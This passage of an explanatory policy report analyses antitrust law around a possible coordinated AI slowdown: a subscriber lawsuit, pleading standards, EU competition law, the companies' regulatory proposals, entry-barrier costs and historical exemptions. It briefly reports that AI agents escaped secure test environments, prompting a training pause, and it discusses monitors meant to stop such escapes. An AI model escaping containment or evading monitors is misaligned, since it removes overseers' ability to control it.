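The plaintiffs ask for a jury trial. Under the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust statute, they also seek treble damages (Section 4) and an injunction (Section 16). The timing problem hurts the damages claim most, because Section 4 requires an injury that has already happened, while Section 16 requires only a threatened loss. A court could therefore let the injunction request proceed even if no subscriber had yet overpaid.

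### What the plaintiffs must plead and how the companies may respond

The case may depend on *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). After Congress opened local telephone markets to competition, the large regional phone companies stayed out of each other's territories. Customers sued, alleging that the companies had agreed to do so. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company had good reason to stay in its own territory even without an agreement. When deciding whether to dismiss a complaint, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, but those facts must plausibly suggest an agreement. Parallel conduct plus a bare claim of conspiracy is not enough.

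The customers in *Twombly* also relied on a public statement by the chief executive of Qwest, a phone company. He had said that competing in a neighbor's territory might be a way to make a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right". The court read the rest of the newspaper article and found that he had also given an ordinary business reason. The judge in *Buist* can likewise read all of Amodei's essay, including the passages where he asks governments to act.

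The federal appeals court for California has held that an antitrust complaint should explain who did what, to whom, where and when. The subscribers can name the executives and give the hour at which they posted, but they have more trouble saying what the executives agreed to do. Nobody publicly set a maximum speed, named a model to delay or chose a date. Altman's one specific commitment was to bring in evaluators, which doesn't restrict output. The subscribers' best answer is *Interstate Circuit*, where the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because competing distributors had joined a plan they knew was meant for all of them. But those distributors had actually imposed the plan's restrictions.

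The companies will probably first deny that they agreed to anything. They can say that each executive gave an opinion on public policy and that each company has its own reasons for caution. OpenAI, for example, was pausing its training for a second time after AI agents again escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reported in late September. If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies can argue that it concerned evaluators and common standards, which a court should judge under the rule of reason. They can also invoke Noerr-Pennington for everything they said about regulation, and argue that the plaintiffs have not yet lost any money.

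Some of the companies may try to keep the dispute out of court by invoking arbitration clauses in their customer contracts. In a related case, ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The arbitration ruling may not help the *Buist* plaintiffs much, because they are suing the companies that sold them their subscriptions, while the users in the Microsoft case had bought ChatGPT from OpenAI.

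From what is known of it, the complaint looks vulnerable to dismissal because the plaintiffs can't say which limit the companies agreed on. Their best chance to fix this is to show what the working group discussed. If it discussed how long to hold back new models, the plaintiffs would have a far stronger case than the public posts give them. They would normally need internal documents to find out whether it did, and they may not get those documents unless the complaint survives.

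When Levine updated his account on October 3, the plaintiffs had served all four companies but none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The court had not certified a class and had scheduled the first case conference before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins for December 23, 2026.

### The position in the European Union

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development", which describes a coordinated slowdown quite closely. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law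 required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. The carmakers held back a technology that would have benefited the public, whereas AI companies would say they were holding back a danger. Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Shared safety research could meet those conditions fairly easily. It would be hard for a pause by every leading developer to meet the last one, so companies that wanted to slow down together in Europe would also be much safer with a law that required it.

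## Would the rules the companies ask for keep out new rivals?

A law that requires a slowdown would protect the companies that obey it from most antitrust claims, but Ferguson's first complaint was about the laws themselves, which he called barriers to entry. He didn't say which laws he meant in the remarks Reuters quoted, but Anthropic and OpenAI have described the rules they want in enough detail to estimate what a newcomer would have to pay.

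### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Qualified outsiders would test models above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas.

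The essay gives no number for the threshold, but a framework that Anthropic published with it does (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations that make up training) and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and engage an independent evaluator. Fines would grow with worldwide revenue.

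Anthropic has raised its proposed revenue threshold. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, its earlier proposal limited to disclosure, gave about $100 million as an example. Anthropic's proposed compute threshold is lower than the one in California's AI safety law, SB 53, which starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that the law's threshold might miss some powerful models.

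OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's proposal, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't stop a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. Large frontier developers would also need a yearly outside audit. OpenAI wrote that the rules should avoid "unnecessary barriers for startups", but it set no numerical threshold.

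Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this protection for startups "asserted rather than engineered". Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches when it tries to join the frontier companies.

In November Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

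1. Developers assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or to use a new one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models, and the government can block releases, internal use and training.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build later ones.
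5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Relief for small developers | Can the government stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending | Full exemption below the thresholds | Yes, with several options for how |
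| OpenAI, June 2026 | The most capable models; audits for large frontier developers | Stated as a principle, without a number | No |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier companies and models | No figure in Stanton's account | Yes, and training too |

In its June framework, Anthropic also asked for "antitrust carve-outs" so that companies could share intelligence about biological threats. OpenAI asked for "legal certainty" for developers that collaborate on safety, presumably including certainty about antitrust law. So the combination of requests that alarmed Ferguson in September had already appeared in June. But the requests concerned things like threat warnings and test methods, and neither company asked in these documents for permission to agree on the pace of development.

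### What a $20 million requirement would cost

Suppose that testing, audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. If each keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before this cost, the large company's profit falls from $5 billion to $4.98 billion, and the small one goes from a $10 million profit to a $10 million loss.

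A $500 million threshold protects the small company but creates a new problem for companies that grow past it. The table shows yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| Yearly revenue | No rule | Every developer pays | Only developers above $500 million pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| $500 million | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| $510 million | 51 | 31 | 31 |
| $700 million | 70 | 50 | 50 |
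| $50 billion | 5,000 | 4,980 | 4,980 |

A developer with $500 million in revenue would have to reach $700 million to get back to the same profit. Until then, it has a reason to stop growing or to sell itself to a larger company.

The gap between $500 million and $700 million in annual revenue would matter little to a fast-growing challenger. By August 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue rate was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A company growing that fast would cross the gap in about six weeks. The gap matters more for a developer with a steady business in one specialty.

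Congress could also make the jump more gradual. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common industry fund. A fund that charged 0.1% of revenue would collect $50 million from the largest company in the table and $600,000 from one with $600 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would instead add duties in three steps as developers grow, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

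The other half of Anthropic's size test, $1 billion in research spending, would reach some newcomers before they had any customers. For a startup that spends $1.2 billion a year and has nothing on sale, the $20 million fee would add less than 2% to spending, so the fee alone probably wouldn't keep it out. A delay in approval could keep it out, however. If the startup had to wait three months, it would spend $300 million in that time, 15 times the fee, while an incumbent also waiting for approval kept selling its previous model.

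Anthropic's June framework wouldn't normally make companies wait in line, because the agency would act only after it found a violation, such as a missing evaluation or an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's deadline would limit the wait. Amodei's November principles are more worrying because they combine mandatory tests with the power to block a model, and the wait would depend heavily on how many testers the government licensed.

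### What happened to entry under other regulations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied recent case in technology. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that new app entry fell by half in the following quarters.

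Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU users. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

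These results support Ferguson's general point that a rule can help large companies even if nobody designed it to. They don't carry over well to Anthropic's framework, because the GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app, while Khan counts roughly five frontier AI developers. The GDPR would be a much closer comparison if Congress adopted OpenAI's plan and set the threshold low. Customers might also react to AI rules as the websites did. A hospital that wants to avoid trouble may choose a supplier the regulator already knows, even if smaller suppliers are exempt.

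Medical devices are a better parallel for testing before release, since the US Food and Drug Administration must approve high-risk devices before companies can sell them. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than the devices that followed it. Small companies were less likely to be first. But approval went faster once the agency published objective guidelines.

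This would partly help newcomers in AI. The first model with a new dangerous capability will usually come from one of the leading companies, which would wait longest while testers worked out what to look for. A company six months behind would find the tests ready. A small developer with an original design would be worst off, because it would face a long first review with the least money to get through it.

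Thresholds can also encourage companies to stay just below them. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French companies from 1995 to 2007. Many French labor laws start to apply at 50 employees, and an unusual number of companies stayed just below that size. The economists estimated that the rules cost companies as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. AI developers could likewise stay just below Anthropic's compute threshold by planning a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That might not reduce safety if smaller training runs produced weaker models, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. Anthropic concedes that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

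### How much competition there is to lose

A few weeks before Georgetown, Ferguson had described competition among AI developers as ferocious. Anthropic's revenue growth fits that description, because a company could not multiply its sales by seven in under a year if customers were stuck with their old suppliers. But few companies have grown this way, and they were already at the frontier.

The number of rivals a developer has also depends on how hard the customer's task is. Kahn describes a test published in August 2026 in which AI models played 70 new text games without being told the rules or the objective. Claude Opus 5 solved all the games in the easiest group, while models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies mostly solved between 70% and 80%. In the hardest group, Opus 5 solved 20% and the others less than 5%. This is only one test, but it suggests that customers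 had many suppliers to choose from for easy work, including cheap ones, and few for very hard work.

Much of the cheap competition comes from open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, not counting earlier research. A $20 million compliance bill would have been more than three times that.

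DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen below Anthropic's threshold. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The model is now two years old, and matching today's leaders will probably take much more computing power. Still, the example suggests that a company can put real pressure on incumbents without using enough computing power to fall under Anthropic's rules.

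Startups that build products on other companies' models would be even further from the threshold because they don't train frontier models. Kahn reports that one of them, Lovable, is valued at $13.3 billion.

### The dispute over open-weight models

David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. In Kahn's summary, the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models. Sacks also warned that an AI regulator, "a DMV for AI", would create long waits for model approval.

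Open-weight developers have a particular reason to fear release controls. Suppose two companies build equally capable models that can give useful help with a biological weapon. The first keeps its weights private. It can filter dangerous questions, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, so an evaluator may conclude that its model is safe enough. The second wants to publish its weights. Once it does, users can remove the model's built-in refusals, and the company can't monitor them or take the model back, so the evaluator may well fail the model.

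Both June proposals would produce this result. Anthropic proposes assessing whether models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe once active safeguards are taken into account, and OpenAI also wants evaluators to assess systems together with their safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure danger, since a published model is harder to control. It also gives a commercial advantage to companies that sell access to private models, as Anthropic does.

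Another of the rules, a duty to report incidents, burdens open-weight developers less. Khan points out that a developer can't observe incidents once people run the model on their own computers, so the duty hardly affects open models.

Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, a month before he asked for the waiver. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", and he pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's capabilities. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but argued that open models only partly solve this because they also take a lot of computing power to train and run. He said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" and deal with their specific risks.

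The June framework supports him on small developers. Its revenue threshold is five times as high as the company's earlier example, and fines that scale with revenue hurt the largest companies most. He had stated an intention on open weights but had not proposed a rule. Lawmakers could write one based on how much danger a release adds to what people can already download. Under that test, an American company could publish a model no more dangerous than a Chinese one already in circulation. Blocking such a model would remove a competitor with almost no gain in safety.

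Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, thinks Sacks exaggerates the conflict between safety rules and competition. He notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks all regulation creates monopolies, but losing one frontier developer out of five would be serious in a way that losing a hundred restaurants would not.

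### Which requests fit Ferguson's description

Requiring reports, incident notices and audits only above Anthropic's thresholds would do little to keep out new rivals. A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research can afford them, and one that spends less will usually be exempt.

A bill that Anthropic drafted is further evidence that it does not want to load rivals with compliance costs. Politico published a leaked copy in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft put the ideas of the June framework into legislative language. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft let evaluators certify themselves. A company that hoped to keep out startups would want audits to be expensive,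 but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome ones.

The draft also made it hard to block a model. The government could act only against an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Hashim adds that the government would first have to convince a federal court. He thinks Anthropic's business interests influenced these limits. He may be right, but he describes an interest in weak rules for Anthropic itself, which is nearly the opposite of what Ferguson suspected.

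One requirement in OpenAI's blueprint fits Ferguson's description better. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, and in sensitive areas would also stop buying products built on them. If CAISI missed the deadline, a newcomer could release its model to the public but might still have no evaluation to show a government buyer. CAISI would also develop its test methods with the frontier developers. Khan warns that a neutral law based on tests the industry wrote is "in effect, an industry regime". Incumbents could gain more from a test designed around their own models than from any fee.

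The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval. States could then respond to new dangers before Congress did, but a developer might have to satisfy several regulators. If ten states each added $2 million in fixed costs, the total would double from $20 million to $40 million, and the increase would again weigh most on the smallest developer above the threshold.

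Amodei's speed limit and his call to pace the whole industry could help newcomers or shut them out, depending on the design. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability measure and a challenger's scores 60. If the law lets each company improve by at most 10 points a year, and both improve by the maximum, the leader will be at 140 in four years and the challenger at 100, so the rule will have protected the leader's 40-point advantage. If the law instead forbids anyone to go above 110 next year, the challenger can catch up, although it can't overtake the leader until the limit rises. Anthropic has said it prefers to slow only the best models, which suggests the second design. The principle as Stanton reports it, a limit on how fast capabilities advance "across the industry", would allow either design.

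The clearest barriers in the proposals are aimed at China. Amodei wants the United States to deny China advanced chips, block shipments of chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese access to data centers abroad and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI also wants stricter export controls. Both companies cite national security as the reason to hold back foreign competitors, but the measures would also protect American incumbents from some of their cheapest competition. A broad ban on distillation could also deprive American startups of a cheap way to train models.

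## What earlier exemptions and safety agreements show

Rules that spare newcomers would address only part of Ferguson's complaint. He also objects to the exemption itself because he fears that competitors allowed to discuss safety will end up colluding. American companies have cooperated on safety and research for decades, with and without legal protection, and the results have varied considerably.

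### The carmakers' agreement on pollution controls

By the early 1950s, researchers had traced much of the smog in American cities to cars. On July 1, 1955, the carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. They also agreed to exchange technical data through their trade association. Federal judge Manuel Real wrote in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that no company could release information about a device or announce that it would use one unless the others agreed.

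The carmakers had a respectable reason to pool their work. A driver who pays for a cleaner engine breathes the same air as everyone else, so adding a pollution-control device would raise a car's price without making it much more attractive to buyers. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the federal government had encouraged the companies to work together.

On January 10, 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on those controls from outsiders.

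Much of the case concerned a simple device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the buyer $5 to $10, and the companies put it on all cars from the 1963 models onward. The department contended that they could have done so a year earlier but agreed to wait. It also accused executives of lying when they said that exhaust controls for all 1966 models were technologically impossible. TIME reported that, according to the department, the companies installed the controls on those models only because outside firms had developed similar devices.

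Fifteen states filed their own complaint the following year. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleges that some carmakers were willing to install the crankcase device nationally on 1962 models, and would have done so without the agreement. The states also objected to a rule that if an outside inventor licensed a device to one carmaker, the others had to get equally good terms. Under that rule, Ford could not gain a lead over General Motors by buying a better device first, so it had little reason to look for one.

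The alleged agreement would also have deprived regulators of evidence. An official who wants to make a device compulsory has to show that carmakers can install it. Once one company has done so, the others can hardly call it impossible, but if they all promise to adopt it at the same time, no company provides that example. California got its evidence from outside firms, approving four of their exhaust devices in 1964, which led to the requirement for 1966 models.

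### A settlement without a verdict

A grand jury had investigated the carmakers for eighteen months without returning an indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the civil suit ended in a consent decree in October 1969. The companies promised to stop the alleged conduct but paid no damages. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the decree and noted that the companies had refused to admit liability. Cities, counties and states wanted an admission to use in their own suits for treble damages.

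No court decided whether the companies had delayed the devices. Judge Real, who heard the states' and cities' suits, assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had made some agreement to delay. He called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular" and wrote that individual companies had often used the agreement for selfish aims, but that the cross-licensing agreement was not illegal in itself. The case is therefore good evidence of how a safety agreement can hold back safety, but it shows less clearly that this one did.

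The plaintiffs wanted the carmakers to fit controls to older cars at their own expense. Real dismissed the suits because antitrust remedies exist to restore competition, and dirty air was a different kind of injury. The appeals court agreed in 1976. The plaintiffs had conceded that the violation was over and that the harm they wanted to undo was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

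Victims of an AI accident could face the same difficulty. If developers had secretly agreed to postpone a safeguard, antitrust law could break up the agreement, but the victims would probably have to use other laws to recover their losses.

The original decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to relax it. In *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, Curtis (1982) set that agreement aside because the law required the department to explain the change publicly and invite comments, and it had done neither.

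The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which Judge Curtis approved a year later, allowed the carmakers to do joint research that was otherwise lawful. It barred them from agreeing to delay a device, to restrict each company's choice of installation date, or to refrain from filing individual statements with regulators. If they agreed to limit publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. The judgment expired after five years.

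The carmakers allegedly delayed the safeguard while they kept selling the dangerous product, whereas an AI slowdown would delay the dangerous product itself. But AI companies also need safeguards, and could delay those. For example, three developers might each be able to install a monitor that stops AI agents from escaping test environments but makes their models 5% slower. If they agreed that none would install it until all were ready, they would be doing what the carmakers allegedly did. Under the 1982 terms, they could share the monitor's design, but each would have to choose its own installation date.

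### Joint research under the 1984 act

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to encourage competitors to do research together. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to organizations that develop technical standards in 2004. The law makes antitrust suits less dangerous for those it covers but does not exempt them from being sued.

The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains how. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, whether or not it has told the government anything. A venture that wins an antitrust damages suit may also recover its legal fees. To replace treble damages with single damages, the venture must take these steps:

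1. It notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement.
2. It names its members and describes its nature and objectives.
3. The department publishes the members' names and the general area of work in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.
4. The venture reports any later change in its membership or aims.

The agencies don't approve the venture, and they keep the rest of the filing confidential. Customers and competitors learn that the venture exists and can sue if it causes harm.

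Companies A and B in the earlier example would have signed their slowdown agreement if they had faced only single damages, but the act would not have covered it. The act's definitions, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 4301*, exclude agreements that restrict production outside the venture or that restrict a member's other activities in ways the venture doesn't reasonably need. The carmakers' veto over one another's announcements would have been hard to justify under the second limit.

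Even with those exclusions, some companies seem to have used research ventures to collude. Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* examined ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. In 1993 the Justice Department began promising automatic amnesty to the first company to confess to a cartel, if no investigation had begun. That made confessing much more attractive and collusion riskier, but left the benefits of research unchanged. If companies had been joining ventures only for the research, the policy should not have affected their decisions to join.

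The average probability of joining a venture fell by an estimated 41% among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34% among telecommunications companies and 33% among oil refiners. The estimates vary widely with how one defines the market, and for telecommunications they range from 20% to 94%. They also don't mean that 41% of computer ventures were cartels, because some lawyers may have become more nervous about any meeting between competitors, which would reduce innocent ventures as well. Sovinsky concludes only that the results are consistent with the idea that ventures partly served to help firms collude.

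Röller, Seldeslachts and Tomaso Duso used market shares to look for collusion among members of research ventures. When members secretly hold back output, customers go elsewhere and the members' combined share falls. If two bakeries sell 500 loaves each and a third sells 200, the two have 83% of the market. If they cut back to 400 each and the third still sells 200, their share falls to 80%. The economists found robust evidence of collusion in large research networks between direct competitors. A safety effort that included every frontier AI company would be such a network.

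### Agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further than the research law because it gives companies a defense against both civil and criminal antitrust cases. In return, the government controls the process from the start.

Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, officials can invite companies to work out a voluntary agreement once the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. An official chairs the drafting meetings and sends a verbatim transcript to the attorney general and the FTC chairman. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the FTC chairman and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. The attorney general would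 therefore have to consult Ferguson on any such agreement about AI.

The FTC and the Justice Department monitor the agreement after it takes effect. Under amendments that Congress passed in 1991, a company claiming the defense has to prove that it qualifies. It loses the defense if it acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

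National defense here is broad enough to include preparing for and recovering from national emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. Unlike the Justice Department's April 2020 letter to medical distributors, the section 708 defense also works against private plaintiffs.

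Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress keeps extending it. Section 708 is one of the few provisions with no expiry date, so companies keep its protection even if Congress doesn't extend the rest.

This makes section 708 the closest thing in existing law to protection for an AI slowdown. A president could argue that AI agents capable of taking over the internet threaten critical infrastructure, which the act counts as part of national defense. That argument is untested. Officials have used the section to get more of something, such as medical supplies or ships for the military, and its heading refers to expanding "production capacity and supply", so a court might doubt that Congress meant it to cover an agreement to supply less. The president would also have to want the agreement, since companies can't start the process on their own.

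### Sharing cyber threats under the 2015 law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains a true antitrust exemption with very little supervision. Private companies can share signs of a cyberattack and defensive measures, and can help each other prevent or investigate attacks. Under the law, as Felstead quotes it, doing this for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". Companies don't have to notify an agency or publish what they share.

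Congress could be generous because the protected conduct is narrow. Telling other banks which address an attack came from doesn't help them fix interest rates. The act also expressly excludes price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of future competitive plans from its protection. An AI company could probably use a similar law to report how an agent escaped, but not to tell rivals when its next model would come out.

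The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress still exempted such sharing from antitrust law the following year, partly because companies remained worried about liability. AI companies can cite this as evidence that official guidance doesn't always reassure competitors enough to cooperate.

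The 2015 law also shows a drawback of expiry dates. Congress let it lapse on September 30, 2025, revived it about six weeks later, and has since relied on short extensions, one of which ran to September 30, 2026. The exemption covers exchanges after that date only if Congress has renewed it again. Companies may well stop sending threat reports if their lawyers have to check each autumn whether the reports are still protected.

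### The broad exemption for insurance

Insurers got a much wider exemption. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurance, in a case against fire insurers accused of fixing premiums across six southern states. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, named after Senators Pat McCarran and Homer Ferguson. The act exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it, but federal law still applies to boycotts, coercion and intimidation.

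Some cooperation between insurers helps customers. A small insurer that covers 1,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of a fire in a year, expects ten fires, but the number typically varies by about three, or roughly 30%. If insurers pool records on 100,000 houses, they expect 1,000 fires, with a typical variation of about 3%. The pooled records let the small insurer set a sensible premium and compete with large ones.

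Insurers can pool records without agreeing on premiums or coverage, but the exemption also protected much of that agreement. Nineteen states later accused insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) of working together to force some types of business liability coverage, including pollution coverage, off the market. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court let part of the case continue because the states had alleged boycotts. Without a boycott, the exemption could have protected an agreement to offer customers less coverage.

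State supervision also turned out to be a weak condition. In *FTC v. National Casualty* (1958), the Supreme Court held that states regulated insurers' advertising, as the act required, because they had laws against deceptive practices. The states did not have to show that they enforced those laws well. The court was stricter in *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), which concerned a separate protection for conduct that states authorize. Title insurers had jointly set fees that took effect unless state officials objected. The court said this protection requires officials to actually review the fees, not just have the power to object.

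The exemption's cost to customers is less clear than its reputation suggests. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected that repealing it for health insurers would not significantly affect premiums, largely because state laws already prohibited the exempted conduct. That estimate covers only one branch of insurance and depends on the state laws working. In January 2021, about 75 years after creating the exemption, Congress ended it for health insurers but let them continue one useful form of cooperation, pooling records of past losses.

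### Four safeguards compared

| Arrangement | Scope | Government supervision | Disclosure | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmakers' agreement, 1955 | Patents, technical data, publicity and, allegedly, installation dates | Encouragement only | Members could veto publicity | Members renewed it themselves |
| Research act, 1984 | Joint research and production, and standards bodies | Agencies receive notice but don't approve | Members and general aim become public | None |
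| Section 708 | Conduct under an approved agreement | Officials approve and monitor | Transcripts go to the enforcers | Agreements end after five years unless renewed |
| Cyber threat sharing, 2015 | Threat information, defensive measures and help against attacks | None over private exchanges | No public notice | Ends unless Congress extends it |
| Insurance exemption, 1945 | The business of insurance, except boycotts | State regulators, of varying strictness | Depends on the state | None |

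These safeguards can partly replace one another. Cyber threat sharing has almost no supervision, but its scope is so narrow that companies have little to collude about. Section 708 can cover much more because officials are present. By contrast, the insurance exemption had a wide scope, uncertain supervision and no expiry date, and the carmakers' agreement included a veto over publicity and had no effective outside check.

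Amodei's proposed waiver for certain safety conversations therefore has precedents. Congress could limit it to threats, incidents and test methods, as in the 2015 law, and require public notice, as in the research act. Talks about how long to delay a model would need stricter conditions, because even the 2015 law doesn't cover future competitive plans.

An exemption for an agreement on pace could borrow from each case. It could cover only models with a specified dangerous capability, such as breaking out of a sealed environment. Each developer would stay free to adopt stronger safeguards, publish its safety findings and give regulators its own opinion. The carmakers lost or gave up some of these freedoms, and companies that only want safety don't need to restrict them.

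To supervise the pauses, an official would have to review the test results and approve each one, since the title insurers' case shows that a power to object may mean little. The companies would publish the terms and length of the pause but could keep the technical details of the danger confidential. The pause would end after perhaps three months unless the official renewed it. If ten million subscribers each overpay by $3 a month, an unjustified pause would cost them $90 million in three months, before somebody has to defend it again, compared with $360 million over a year.

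But these precedents support safety talks better than they support a slowdown. The research and cybersecurity laws protect companies' efforts to learn more, and they prevent collusion largely by excluding agreements on output or future plans. An exemption for a slowdown couldn't exclude agreements on output, because a slowdown is one. Ferguson's worry that an exemption makes other collusion harder to detect therefore applies more strongly to a slowdown.

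Supervisors would also find it harder to tell whether a slowdown was working. Judge Real could look at what the carmakers' research had produced after several years and call it unimpressive. A successful slowdown would mainly prevent accidents, but there might be no accidents after a useless one either. Supervisors would have to judge a slowdown by what developers did with the extra time, such as whether they fixed the faults that had triggered the pause.

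## What the federal government did after the warning

The safeguards used in earlier exemptions would help AI companies only if the federal government granted a new one. In the weeks after Ferguson's remarks, the Trump administration publicly criticized the request, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies. By early December, Congress had passed neither an exemption nor a law to slow AI development.

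### The exemption request and the "moat-digging" charge

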